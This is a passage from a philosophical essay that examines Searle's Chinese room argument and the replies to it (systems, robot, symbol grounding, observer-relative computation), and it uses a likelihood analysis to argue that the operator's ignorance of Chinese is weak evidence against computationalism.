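4. Therefore programs are not sufficient for minds.

The first premise is meant to follow from what a program is. A rule might tell a machine to erase one symbol, print another and move the tape one square to the left. The machine can do this whatever the symbols stand for, even if they stand for nothing. The second premise says that our thoughts are about things. Searle's examples are thinking about Kansas City and wishing for a cold beer. If we add that brains cause minds, it follows that brains don't cause them just by running programs.

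Most of the dispute is about the third premise, and Searle gives different accounts of how we know it. In *Can Computers Think?* he calls it a conceptual truth and says the point of the room is "to remind us of a fact that we knew all along". In the later *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (Searle 1990), he introduces it as the point the room "demonstrated", then says that at one level it is true by definition.

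If the premise that syntax doesn't guarantee semantics is true by definition, Searle's argument doesn't need the room. But the definitions seem to show only that syntax and semantics are different, and one property can guarantee a different one. For example, any triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles. So Searle needs more than the meanings of the two words to support the premise.

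If the room is supposed to demonstrate the third premise, then that premise is no better supported than the step from the man to the whole system. In 1984 Searle defended that step against the systems reply by saying that the system, like the man, has no way to get from syntax to semantics. This defense assumes the third premise, so it is circular if the room is also supposed to support that premise.

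### Chess moves and share prices

Searle offers a better reason in 1990, which is that the symbols have no meaning of their own. Even if Chinese thinking were going on in the room undetected, he argues, nothing about the symbols would make it Chinese. The man might decide that they stand for moves in a game of chess, and a woman looking in through the window might take them for predictions about the stock market. Searle says there is no limit to such interpretations.

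These examples make reinterpretation look too easy. For the chess reading to work, every conversation the program could produce would have to be readable as a sensible game, and we have no reason to think that any reading does this. But less dramatic reinterpretations are harder to rule out. Hilary Putnam argued that we could change what the words of a language refer to, with compensating changes throughout, so that every true sentence stayed true. If so, the relations among the symbols don't by themselves determine which symbol refers to hamburgers.

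This is a serious problem for computationalists whatever the man understands. Some of them reply that a symbol's meaning is simply its role among the other symbols, and that a rich enough pattern will rule out all but one interpretation. That theory of meaning is disputed, and they would have to argue for it.

The problem also arises for brains if we consider only the pattern in which neurons fire. Since some of our thoughts are about hamburgers, either the pattern is enough to determine what our thoughts are about or something else helps to determine it. Searle thinks this other factor is the biology of the brain, but his argument doesn't show this, and it might equally be our dealings with hamburgers.

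### Recipes and cakes

Other critics think Searle goes wrong earlier, by treating a running program as if it were a text. Daniel Dennett and Margaret Boden both object that strong AI is about running programs. A printed program does nothing, but when a computer runs it, each physical state causes the next. Boden argued that because a program's instructions make the machine do things, the program already has a minimal semantics.

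John Haugeland similarly says that we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we take its processor to respond to the program as meaningful (quoted in Müller 2009, *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*). The philosopher Vincent Müller disagrees, using Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely acting in accordance with one. A vending machine takes coins and delivers a can without understanding any rule, and he thinks a computer's switches work the same way.

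Even if Boden and Haugeland are right, the meanings they identify are the wrong ones for this purpose. The processor responds to instructions such as "copy this symbol". The man in the room understands these instructions, but he learns nothing about restaurants from them. The more important part of the objection is that a running program has causal properties that a text lacks.

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers parodies Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false, although the premises look as good as Searle's. A recipe isn't crumbly, but the process it specifies produces a crumbly cake. Similarly, a program might have no semantics even though running it produces something that does.

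Searle could answer that cakes are crumbly because of their ingredients. A recipe specifies flour and butter, and a cook who followed the same steps with wet sand would not get a cake. A program doesn't specify what it must run on, so anything it guarantees must hold whether it runs on silicon, water pipes or paper, and can't depend on the special properties of any of them.

Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Searle replies that electromagnetic waves have physical powers for scientists to discover, whereas the only power symbols have as symbols is to bring about the next step of the program. He grants that computers could logically give off consciousness, just as his own give off heat and a humming noise, but says this would be due to the hardware, which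 strong AI considers irrelevant. Harnad adds that the slow waves from the magnet are light, and are invisible only because our eyes can't detect them. He knows of no reason to expect that faster or more complex symbol manipulation would become understanding.

I think the cake parody works against Searle's argument as he states it, but he can repair the argument. All machines running the same program share a pattern of causes and effects, whatever they are made of. Searle could say that no such pattern is sufficient for semantics. The parody would then fail, because crumbliness plainly depends on more than a pattern of causes and effects. But the new premise isn't true by definition, and computationalists reject it. Chalmers meant his gradual replacement argument to show that a similar claim about consciousness is false.

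### Does my wall run a word processor?

Searle later decided that he had granted computationalists too much by allowing that computers have syntax. *Can Computers Think?* hints at this when it says we can describe the pen on his desk as a digital computer running the program "Stay there." In 1984 he treated this as a trivial sense of "computer." By 1990 he claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

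He concludes that computation is relative to an observer. A physical state counts as a 0, a 1 or any other symbol, he thinks, only because someone uses it or interprets it as one. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, saying that the brain runs a program therefore implies that there is a mind to interpret what the brain does, so we can't then use the program to explain the mind.

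Searle's claim that a program runs only relative to an observer rests on a new argument, not on the room. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he distinguishes the question in his title from whether the mind is a program, which he thinks he answered with the room in 1980. The two arguments also fit together rather badly. The room was supposed to show that the program is running and there is still no understanding. If a program runs only relative to an observer, it's less clear what the man's failure to understand Chinese is evidence about.

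If walls ran every program, computationalism would face a much more serious problem than the Chinese room. A wall would be running the program for speaking Chinese, so on the computational view it would understand Chinese. Müller instead says that computationalism would become vacuous, since trains, trees and bumblebees would all be computers. He doubts that Searle is right about this.

Block, Chalmers and Haugeland all answer that running a program involves more than passing through the right series of states. A molecule-by-molecule record of the wall might let us pair its states, after the fact, with those of a computer on which someone typed the letter A. But if the person had typed B, the computer would have gone into a different state, and nothing in the wall corresponds to this. The man copying from a sheet of ready-made answers fails to run the Chinese program for the same reason.

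Chalmers pointed out that the requirement needs strengthening. If a rock contains a clock and a dial, we can match its states to those of any program that takes no input, even if the match must also cover what would have happened from other starting points. He therefore requires the program's states to have parts, each matched to a separate part of the physical system, and these physical parts must depend on each other in the right way. Rocks and walls don't satisfy this for any interesting program.

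We still have some freedom of interpretation. Müller gives the example of a set of switches whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. We can describe it as doing logic, or as adding two binary digits and ignoring the carry. But we can't describe it however we like, because how its output depends on its inputs is a fact about the switches.

I think this is a good answer to Searle, but it commits computationalists to saying that a system's mind depends partly on what the system would have done given other inputs. Maudlin designed his machine Olympia to make that look absurd, since the clockwork that would give it the right responses to other inputs never moves. Someone persuaded by Maudlin can't dismiss Searle's wall so easily.

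### Putting the room inside a robot

The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, accepts that the room shows that symbols cut off from the world are meaningless, but holds that causal contact with the world could give them meaning. Suppose the computer controls a robot that has a television camera, arms and legs, and that hammers nails, eats and drinks. The computer's symbol for hamburgers would then be caused by hamburgers and would help the robot pick them up.

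Searle points out that this reply concedes that thinking is not solely a matter of manipulating symbols. That is true, and anyone who gives the reply has to abandon strict computationalism. But they can still be functionalists of a broader kind and believe that a metal machine could understand Chinese.

Searle's main answer is to imagine himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out move its legs, but he doesn't know this. When the robot picks up a hamburger, he just receives another symbol that means nothing to him. He says the robot's interactions with the world are irrelevant unless some mind represents them.

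As before, the thought experiment shows only that the man doesn't learn what the symbols mean, whereas the reply was about the robot. Requiring a mind to represent the causal connection is also too strict. Most people who think about hamburgers have no idea how light from a hamburger affects the visual cortex, but their thoughts are still about hamburgers.

Searle is more convincing when he says that sensor data are only more symbols. A picture reaches the program as a string of digits, and a program that receives digits from a camera is, considered by itself, no better placed to understand them than one that receives them from a keyboard. Supporters of the robot reply have to say that the origin of the digits matters, even though nothing inside the computer differs as a result. Many philosophers believe that meaning depends on history and surroundings in this way, but it's a substantial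 claim.

### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad defends Searle against computationalists but thinks a robot might understand. He compares getting meaning from symbols alone to learning words from a dictionary. If you don't already know what some of the words mean from experience, each definition only leads to more words you don't understand. He calls this the symbol grounding problem, and thinks the solution is to connect some symbols to the ability to recognise and handle the things they refer to.

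Harnad therefore proposes a stricter version of the Turing test, in which the candidate must be able to do everything people can do in the world as well as in writing. He compares the task to building an artificial duck. Testing a machine only through written exchanges is like requiring only that the duck quack, though he admits that human language draws on far more of our abilities than quacking does on a duck's.

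He also thinks his robot is safe from Searle's argument, because the periscope requires Searle to be the whole system. If Searle handles only the symbols from the robot's camera, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so his failure to see the objects in front of the robot doesn't show that the robot fails to see them. If he does the camera's job as well, he has to look at the objects, and then he sees them.

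This brings Harnad surprisingly close to the people he criticises. He says the man inside the robot proves nothing because he is only part of it, which is what supporters of the systems reply say about the man in the room. The difference is that Searle can memorise the rulebook and so contain the whole system himself, which he can't do when the system includes a camera. That matters if the internalised room is a good answer to the systems reply. If it isn't, the original room is no more of a threat to computationalism than the man inside the robot is to Harnad's view.

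Harnad says that no test, including his own, could prove that a robot had a mind, and that we have no better evidence about each other's minds. He also thinks Searle was wrong to conclude that we must turn to the brain. If the periscope works, it rules out only the view that thinking is nothing but computation, so thinking might still be partly computation.

### Wanting to mean something

Müller doubts that causal contact is enough to give symbols meaning. The word "gold" has causal connections with the metal, but also with jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and fake gold that nobody has detected. He argues that we have to mention what speakers intend to refer to in order to pick out the right connection. A system whose symbols are all meaningless has no intentions, so it can't give them meaning in this way.

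Müller turns this into a dilemma for computationalists. If the mind computes with symbols that already have meaning, it can't have acquired all its meanings by computing, because it needed some to begin with. If its symbols start out meaningless, it has no desires, interests or attention with which to acquire any meanings. He concludes that computationalists have to accept in both cases that some meanings are innate.

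Müller applies the same idea to the Chinese room. He agrees with the critics that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the system is ignorant of it too. But he thinks Searle was too generous, because the man understands his English instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and may want to learn it, and a purely syntactic system can do none of these things. Müller therefore thinks computationalists still have to explain how such a system could understand anything. He suggests that the missing ingredient is desire, which he thinks is not computational.

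Asking for an explanation is reasonable, but Müller's dilemma doesn't refute computationalism. Jerry Fodor was a computationalist who accepted innate meanings, and other computationalists can too. The second half of the dilemma also assumes that no arrangement of meaningless symbols could amount to a desire, which computationalists deny. Our distant ancestors had no intentions, yet their descendants came to have thoughts about things without anyone first intending it. If such thoughts could arise through evolution, we need a reason to think they could not arise in a machine in contact with the world.

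### Which arguments need the man?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Searle's original argument rests on two claims, that brains cause minds and that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics, neither of which mentions a room. We can support the second by asking what would fix the interpretation of the symbols, a question that is just as hard when an ordinary computer is shuffling them. The claim that computation is relative to an observer doesn't need the room either, and Harnad's dictionary example raises the grounding problem without it, so the man in the room at most illustrates these arguments.

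Harnad's periscope argument depends on the man in the room, because it works only if whatever runs the program can tell us what it understands. It is therefore the only argument here in which the man's ignorance of Chinese is evidence.

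## Would the man be ignorant whichever view is true?

Harnad treats the man's ignorance as a test result that counts against computationalism, because he thinks the man would come to understand Chinese if computationalism were true. But a result counts against a theory only if the theory gave us some reason to expect a different one, and most computationalists never expected the man to learn any Chinese. They think he would be equally ignorant whether they or Searle were right.

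### The same result either way

Suppose you find your lawn wet in the morning and wonder whether it rained or the sprinkler came on. The wet lawn doesn't help you decide, because it would be wet in both cases. A dry street would help, since rain would have wet the street too. The likelihood ratio is the probability of what you observed if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. For the wet lawn the ratio is about 1, so seeing it shouldn't change your confidence that it rained.

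If something other than the man understands Chinese, either the whole system or a mind that the program creates, the man still only recognises shapes and follows English instructions. We should therefore expect him not to understand Chinese. We should expect the same if Searle is right that no program can produce understanding. The likelihood ratio between the two views is 1, so the man's ignorance gives no reason to move from one to the other.

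The man might learn some Chinese incidentally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Crane argued in 1991 that if Searle also began acting in the world of Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols mean. But that would be ordinary language learning, which is equally likely whether or not Searle is right about programs.

A theory deserves less credit for fitting a result if its supporters adjusted it to fit, so it matters whether computationalists decided the man would be ignorant only after Searle had pointed it out. Before Searle published his article, philosophers were already discussing functionalism as a claim about a large system and not about the people working inside it. In 1974 Lawrence Davis gave a talk at MIT about a giant robot containing telephone lines and offices full of people, where the staff do whatever a functionalist theory of pain requires.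 Daniel Dennett, describing the talk in 1978, wrote that if the theory is true the robot is in real pain because of the "perhaps disinterested and businesslike activities of these bureaucratic teams". The theory did not imply that the clerks would hurt. Also in 1978, Ned Block imagined the population of China phoning one another in the pattern of firing neurons, and asked whether they might collectively be in pain although no individual felt any.

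Zinbiel makes the man's irrelevance easier to see by imagining an operator whose brain damage has left him unable to remember anything beyond the last rule he followed. He still follows rules reliably, so the room's Chinese is as good as ever, but we would hardly ask him what the room understands. Zinbiel argues that a healthy operator has a milder form of the same problem, and that our verdict on the room shouldn't depend on how intelligent we imagine the operator to be.

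We can also vary the program, but whether the man follows the rules for ELIZA or rules for simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, he will say he understands no Chinese. Searle takes this to be a strength of his argument, because it lets him draw a conclusion about every program. But we can learn something from a negative result only if the test would probably have come out positive had there been anything to find. A pregnancy test that came out negative for everyone would be just as consistent, and we couldn't use it to find out who was pregnant.

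The man's ignorance does count against some theories. A crude behaviourist, who thinks understanding is just giving the right answers, should expect the man to understand Chinese once he has memorised the rulebook, because he then produces the answers on his own. A more careful behaviourist could point out that he doesn't behave much like a Chinese speaker. If someone offers him a hamburger in Chinese, he may accept politely and then not take it.

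### A worked example

How much the scenario should change someone's mind depends on which kind of computationalism they took seriously beforehand. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a reader who has never heard of the room divides her confidence among three views.

| View | Before | Chance that the man stays ignorant | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The processor itself comes to understand | 10% | 0% | 0% |
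| The system or a created mind understands | 30% | 100% | 33% |
| No program is enough for understanding | 60% | 100% | 67% |

Let us call the view in the top row the processor version of computationalism, and the one below it the wider version. The man does the processor's job in the room, so his ignorance eliminates the processor version, leaving 90 of the original 100 points. The wider version has 30 of those 90 (33%), and the view that no program is enough has 60 (67%).

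The Chinese room lowers the probability of computationalism as a whole from 40% to 33%, but only because it counts against the processor version. The wider version is still half as likely as the denial of computationalism, as it was at the start.

We get the same answer by treating computationalism as a single hypothesis. Of the reader's 40 points for it, 30 were on the version in which the man is ignorant, so if computationalism is true, the chance of his ignorance is 30/40, or 0.75. If it is false, the chance is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.75, which turns her original odds of 2 to 3 into odds of 1 to 2. Although Searle presents the room as a counterexample, the same reasoning applies, because a counterexample is the extreme case in which the observation has no chance of happening if the theory is true.

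Suppose another reader also starts with 40% for computationalism but puts 30% on the processor version and only 10% on the wider one. Her confidence in computationalism should fall to about 14%, because ruling out the processor version leaves 10 of her remaining 70 points on computationalism. Someone who put all 40% on the wider version should stay at 40%. If these three people argued about whether the room counts against computationalism, each could be right about how much it should change their own confidence.

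### Did anyone think the processor understands?

The size of the loss therefore depends partly on a historical question. Schank's 1978 paper refers to the computer in its title but to the program SAM in its text. Neither is the processor, because a computer also includes memory and a program is software.

Schank also wrote that by "understand" he meant that SAM can create "a linked causal chain of conceptualizations" representing what took place in a story. In the room, such a chain would be on the scratch paper. The man could write it out without knowing what it represented, so we couldn't tell from his ignorance whether it was there. Searle would answer that this is not what he means by understanding, and Schank later moved closer to Searle's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 2015 Schank held that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

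The title of Schank's paper is harder to defend if we take it literally to mean that the physical device understands. In the original room, the device includes the paper as well as the man. Once he has memorised everything, there is no device apart from him, so someone who holds this view must say either that he understands Chinese or that his body contains an understanding he doesn't share. The internalised room is a problem for them, though they can still choose the second answer.

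Searle's wording makes the processor version look like the standard one. He defines strong AI as the claim that the programmed computer "really is a mind", and he says that in the Chinese case "the computer is me". If both are true, strong AI implies that the man in the room is a mind that understands Chinese, and his not understanding it refutes strong AI. But his opponents had accepted at most the definition, not the claim that the man is the computer.

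At least one philosopher accepts the implication. In *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 2*, Restrepo agrees with Searle that the truth of computational cognitive science depends on the man's mental properties. He imagines giving the man a series of psychological tests and strengthened Turing tests, and argues that the results support the view that the man does understand Chinese. On Restrepo's view, if the man didn't understand Chinese, that would count against computationalism. Nearly everyone else in the debate thinks the man doesn't understand it, so Restrepo's version is risky for a computationalist to adopt.

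### Supposing and observing

The same test applies to the claim that the room supports computationalism. A computationalist would most like to cite the room's fluent Chinese, which it produces by computation alone. But Searle only asked his readers to suppose that such a room existed.

If someone asks you to suppose that a pill has cured everyone who took it, you can work out what would follow, but you have no new evidence that the pill works. Searle likewise wrote the fluent answers into his story, so they are certain whether or not computationalism is true, and the ratio is again 1. No real program in 1980 could converse as well as the one in the story. One that did would be an observation, and it might favour a theory that had made such a program more likely.

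The man's ignorance can count against the processor version, even though it too occurs only in a story, because Searle stipulates only that the man knows no Chinese when he enters the room. That he still knows none after running the program is Searle's judgment about what would happen, which he says seems to him "quite obvious". If Searle had simply stipulated that result, it would be no better as evidence than the pill.

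Shaffer blurs this difference. He counts the man's ignorance among the statements that nobody can challenge individually, because they are part of the story. He therefore needs a separate premise, that all the statements could be true together, and this premise again depends on the judgment. Anyone who believed the processor version would reject it, since they would say that a man who ran the right program would no longer be ignorant.

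Some experience supports the judgment that the man would be ignorant. Turing's human computers and Kaernbach's participants all followed rules successfully without learning what the rules were about. Nobody has run a program for fluent Chinese by hand, but it is reasonable to expect the same result. We have no comparable experience for judging whether the man and the paper together, or a mind distinct from both, would understand anything.

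### Learning from a story

The likelihood argument seems to imply that most people who change their minds after hearing about the Chinese room are making a mistake. But people can learn from a story without observing anything. Shaffer compares Searle's scenario with the paradox of a barber who lives in a village and shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves. If he shaves himself, then he doesn't, and if he doesn't, then he does. So no such barber exists, and we can find this out without visiting the village.

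The reader in the worked example had already decided how likely she thought each version of computationalism was, but real people rarely have. Someone might be 40% confident that a programmed computer could understand Chinese without ever having asked which part of it, if any, would do the understanding. The story of the room prompts her to ask. She then has to divide her 40% between the processor version and the wider one before she can tell how much the man's ignorance should lower her confidence.

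She may also notice for the first time that the wider version would allow a man and a heap of paper to support a mind, and find this so hard to believe that she cuts her confidence in that version from 30% to 10%. This can be sensible, because she has discovered a consequence of the theory. But her reaction doesn't depend on the man's ignorance, since she would presumably feel the same if a clockwork arm moved the paper. Whether she should trust that reaction is a separate question.

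So the claim that the scenario should leave everyone's opinion unchanged is too strong. The likelihood argument shows that the man's ignorance is no reason to prefer Searle's view to the wider version of computationalism, but it doesn't rule out learning something by thinking about the room.

Douglas Hofstadter and Dennett defended this use of thought experiments in *The Mind's I* (1981), where they called the questions "not directly empirical questions but rather conceptual ones". Damper, who quotes them, is far less optimistic, but he concedes that the debate has been somewhat useful because it forced Searle's opponents to sharpen their arguments. Block similarly concluded in 2002 that Searle's arguments fail but "do succeed in sharpening our understanding of the nature of intentionality".

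### Other reasons to call the room irrelevant

Several critics dismiss the scenario, though they don't agree on what is wrong with it. Georges Rey wrote in 1986 that the man is just the system's CPU, and Kurzweil called him an implementer of no significance. A blunter form of this objection, found in online discussions, is that the thought experiment is worthless. If you can imagine a conscious machine, you can imagine that the whole system understands, and otherwise you can't, so your verdict on the room only repeats the opinion you already had. This is roughly right about people who had only ever considered the wider version and its denial, but less fair to the reader who initially gave the processor version a 30% chance of being true.

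Jerry Fodor also called Searle's set-up irrelevant, but his reason was that the program isn't running. This was a change from his 1980 comment, where he agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. He thought then that a computer might have beliefs if it had the right causal connections to the world, but that a man sitting in a robot's head was the wrong kind of connection.

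By the time of *Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room* (1991), Fodor required symbols to act directly, with no person intervening. He therefore concluded that the room doesn't run what the brain runs. That makes the room irrelevant to the claim that a system speaks Chinese if it has "strong equivalence" to a Chinese speaker's brain, meaning that it matches the brain's steps as well as its answers.

If Fodor is right, the man never runs the program, so we can't judge the program by his ignorance of Chinese. Searle replied that on Fodor's view the man fails to implement the steps precisely because he sets out to implement them, and that Fodor "offers no argument for this extraordinary claim."

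Fodor's requirement is too strict, as Turing's paper machine showed. It also implies that the program in the room isn't running, so anyone who adopts it can't say that the program produces an understanding the man doesn't share, or cite the room as support for computationalism.

Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, also denies that the man can run whatever program we like, but for a different reason. Searle assumes that he can because of the Church–Turing thesis, which says roughly that a very simple kind of machine can compute anything that any step-by-step method can. Sprevak argues that the thesis doesn't support this assumption and that the assumption is false. The thesis is about which results a machine can reach, and two machines can reach the same results by running different programs. So even if the man could match every answer a program gives, he might not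 be running that program.

Sprevak concludes that someone can accept Searle's argument and still hold that understanding consists in running a program. Searle needs his claim to hold for every program, so a single program that the man couldn't run would leave a gap in his argument. But this would help computationalists only if the program that produces understanding were one the man can't run.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2002 paper by Herbert Simon and Eisenstadt distinguishes two claims that could be called strong AI. Logical strong AI is the claim that any program that passes the Turing test must understand. Empirical strong AI is the claim that a computer can be programmed to convincingly satisfy our ordinary criteria for understanding. They think Searle has refuted the logical claim but has not weakened the empirical one.

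The distinction is useful because one failure can refute a claim about all programs but not a claim that some program will succeed. But Simon and Eisenstadt seem to concede too much to Searle. The room refutes logical strong AI only if nothing in it understands Chinese, and the man's ignorance doesn't show this. They compare the room with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's unconscious cues, and say that watching the man closely could expose him. That would show that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which their opponents already believe.

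Their case for empirical strong AI comes from three actual AI programs rather than from the room, and they call the evidence overwhelming. They argue that understanding a word means using its intension, the part of its meaning that determines which things it applies to. They think we can see programs doing this, and that understanding is easier to establish in a machine than in a person because we can see exactly how the machine works.

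Since these programs exist, this is at least the right kind of evidence. But Searle would ask whether using intensions in this sense amounts to understanding or is only more symbol manipulation. Simon and Eisenstadt also say that the machines learn intensions by associating words with sensory stimuli from the things the words stand for. Their proposal therefore looks more like the robot reply than the claim that a program is enough by itself. Someone could accept it and still agree with Searle about a computer that only exchanges slips of paper.

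In *Searle's Chinese Box*, Hauser (1997) calls Searle's argument "logically and scientifically a dud" against AI proper, which he takes to be the claim that computers can think or do think. Searle could agree that this is not the claim he rejects, because he says only that no computer thinks solely by running a program. Hauser's complaint is therefore stronger against people who cite the room to show that machines will never think than against Searle's stated conclusion.

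### Whose understanding is at issue?

Each side accuses the other of arguing in a circle. Searle says that supporters of the systems reply assume without argument that the system understands. Crane, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, replies that Searle himself assumes his conclusion by simply denying AI's main claim, that thinking is manipulating formal symbols. Crane also thinks the claim is false, so he isn't objecting in order to defend computationalism.

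Shaffer thinks both accusations are fair. Searle can't simply assert that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, because that is what he set out to show. He could claim only that the man lacks the mental states of a native Chinese speaker, but this is not yet a claim about programs in general. Shaffer points out that to reach the general claim, Searle needs the further premise that if the man lacks those states, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

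Searle's argument assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the program hasn't produced understanding. Whether this seems obvious or absurd depends on who you think would do the understanding. If it would have to be the man, his ignorance shows that the program has failed. If it would be the whole system, or a mind the program creates, the assumption is no better than arguing that Chinese speakers' brains don't produce understanding because their neurons don't know Chinese. The thought experiment doesn't establish which of these views is right.

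In the terms of the worked example, Searle in effect assigns all of computationalism's probability to the processor version, so the man's ignorance reduces it to zero. Those who call the man a mere processor assign none of it to that version, so for them his ignorance doesn't lower computationalism's probability. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different numbers, which each side chose before considering the thought experiment.

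Someone can claim that the man would be ignorant on either view without believing that anything in the room understands Chinese. But they must assume that understanding could belong to something other than the person whose work produces it, and Searle could refuse to accept this. He would then need a reason that doesn't depend on the man's ignorance, just as a computationalist needs a reason to believe that something other than the man understands Chinese.

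The way we decide who is responsible for an action doesn't give us such a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the room is inside a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle follows his rules, oblivious. According to the entry, Searle isn't guilty because he is not the agent who did it. That seems right, and it supports separating what the operator does from what the robot does. But it doesn't follow that some other agent is guilty, because destruction can happen without anyone being responsible, as when a landslide destroys a town. We would excuse Searle whether or not the robot had a mind.

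## Can our judgments about such a room be trusted?

A reader may reject computationalism only because she can't believe that a man and a heap of paper could support a mind. The man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't justify her disbelief, since we should expect him to be ignorant whether or not computationalism is true, so she is relying on her reaction to the room as a whole. Several critics think such reactions are very weak evidence, because nobody can properly imagine such a room.

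### Intuition pumps

In his 1980 comment on Searle's article, Daniel Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a term he coined while discussing the argument with Douglas Hofstadter. An intuition pump is a story that makes people feel sure of a conclusion without proving it. Such stories aren't always bad, and Dennett told plenty himself, but he thought this one misled people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still considered it "clearly a fallacious and misleading argument" in 2013.

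Ned Block made a related complaint in 1980, writing that "Searle's argument depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think." Block thought that we sometimes have to set intuitions aside. If certain robots and human beings belong to the same natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whatever we call it, we may have to change our concept of understanding to fit.

Similarly, people used to count whales as fish because they live in the sea and look like fish. Biologists settled the matter by finding that whales breathe air, suckle their young and descend from land mammals, not by asking how much whales seem like fish. Anyone who still insisted that a whale is obviously a fish would only have been telling us how people used to talk.

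But biologists had a well-supported theory to replace the old intuition. Block's point allows a good theory of understanding to overrule our reaction to the room, but it doesn't show that computationalism is such a theory. Jerome Wakefield, who defended a similar point in 2003, agreed that we should judge a computational theory of meaning by what it explains and not by whether it matches our everyday concepts. However, he thought that such theories do badly by this standard because they leave the meanings of symbols too indeterminate.

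The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further than Block. He says that Searle is merely exploring facts about the English word "understand", which people are reluctant to use unless certain stereotypical conditions apply, and that nothing of scientific interest depends on this. Howard Gardner, also a psychologist, had made a similar point in 1985, saying that calling what happens in the room "understanding" stretches the word too far, but he took this as a reason to agree with Searle.

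Searle can reply that his point doesn't depend on the word "understand". The man can do something with English that he can't do with Chinese, and this difference would still be there if we had no word for it. That seems right, but the difference is between two things the man does, so we can't infer from it whether the whole system is more like the man reading English or the man copying Chinese.

### Walking around inside a machine

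The reaction is much older than computers. In his *Monadology*, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until we could walk into it like a mill. He said we would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. He concluded that we should look for perception in a simple substance, not in a machine.

As the encyclopedia points out, we could take the same walk through an enlarged brain, and we would see at best squirts of neurotransmitters and nothing that looked like understanding English. Leibniz might have accepted that the brain doesn't understand, since he didn't think matter could explain perception at all. Searle believes that brains do understand, so he has to admit that failing to find understanding in a thing's parts is sometimes misleading.

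Pinker makes the point with a science fiction story about aliens built quite differently from us. When they discover that human heads are full of meat, they can't believe that humans really think. We know they are wrong, but they might feel as sure as we do when we judge that a room full of paper can't understand.

If close inspection of a system's parts makes us doubt that anything is thinking, even when something is, then our doubts about the room are weak evidence that nothing in it is thinking, though they may still be correct. Similarly, if a smoke alarm stayed silent even in kitchens that were on fire, its silence in your kitchen wouldn't show that the kitchen was safe.

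### A library of four million volumes

A room that ran a program for fluent conversation would be very different from the one most people probably picture, with one thick rulebook, some baskets of symbols and a man who takes a few minutes over each reply. Searle's story encourages this picture, which may be roughly right for a program that only answers questions about restaurants. We can get an idea of the size of a program for fluent conversation from the language models behind present chatbots, which are programs trained on large amounts of text.

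Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to produce each word-piece (a short word or a fragment of a longer one). Each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition, so each word-piece takes about 200 billion operations. If the man does one operation a second without stopping, he needs about 6,300 years to produce a single word-piece.

In that time he would produce perhaps the first half of the word for "hamburger". To finish it today, he would have to have started roughly a thousand years before the invention of writing. An answer of twenty word-pieces would take him about 127,000 years. At fifty parameters to a page and 500 pages to a volume, the parameters alone in his rulebook would fill four million volumes.

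These figures are for one kind of program, and nobody knows how small a program for fluent Chinese could be. Still, they suggest that the room most of us imagine, with a man, a book and a few slips of paper, could not hold the conversation Searle describes. We may be judging that small room and applying our verdict to something the size of a national library.

The room is slow partly because it has only one operator. If all 1.4 billion inhabitants of India shared the arithmetic equally, as in Roger Penrose's version of the story, a word-piece would take less than two and a half minutes, plus the time to pass the numbers around. Someone whose only reason for denying that the room understands is its slowness should be less confident in denying it of the Indian version.

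### Is slow understanding still understanding?

In "Fast Thinking" (1987), Dennett argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. If you can't work out what is happening around you in time to fend for yourself, he said, you are not practically intelligent, however complex you are. A driver who needs a week to recognise a red light is no use, even if she always gets it right. On this view, a slow room might lack an intelligence that a fast computer running the same program has.

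Pinker thinks Searle has slowed the computation down so much that we no longer think of it as understanding, because the understanding we are familiar with is much faster. He worries that the slowness distorts our judgment, whether or not it makes any difference to the room itself.

Tim Maudlin, who imagines a computer that may take a thousand years over one step, holds that extreme slowness does not rule out thinking or consciousness. He disagrees with Dennett, but he and Pinker can both be right. If slowness makes no difference to whether there is understanding but makes us less willing to believe in it, our reaction to a slow system is especially unreliable.

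On understanding, Maudlin has the better case. Someone who takes an hour to read a page of German may understand it as well as someone who takes a minute. The encyclopedia adds that meeting extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. Dennett is right that the room could not look after itself in a dangerous environment. But the people outside only want answers to questions about a story, and those answers can be correct even if they take 127,000 years.

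Dennett's view is also a problem for computationalists. If a fast machine understands Chinese and a slow one running the same program does not, then running the right program isn't enough for understanding. Dennett might not mind, since he has at times endorsed a version of the robot reply, on which understanding also requires more than a program. A strict computationalist can use Pinker's complaint about our judgment, but not Dennett's claim that a slow system really is less of a mind.

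### The magnet in the dark

Pinker supports his complaint with Paul and Patricia Churchland's luminous room (1990). In their story, a man waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and rejects James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of light. But he can wave the magnet only a few times a second, whereas visible light oscillates more than 400 trillion times a second, so the room would be dark even though Maxwell was right.

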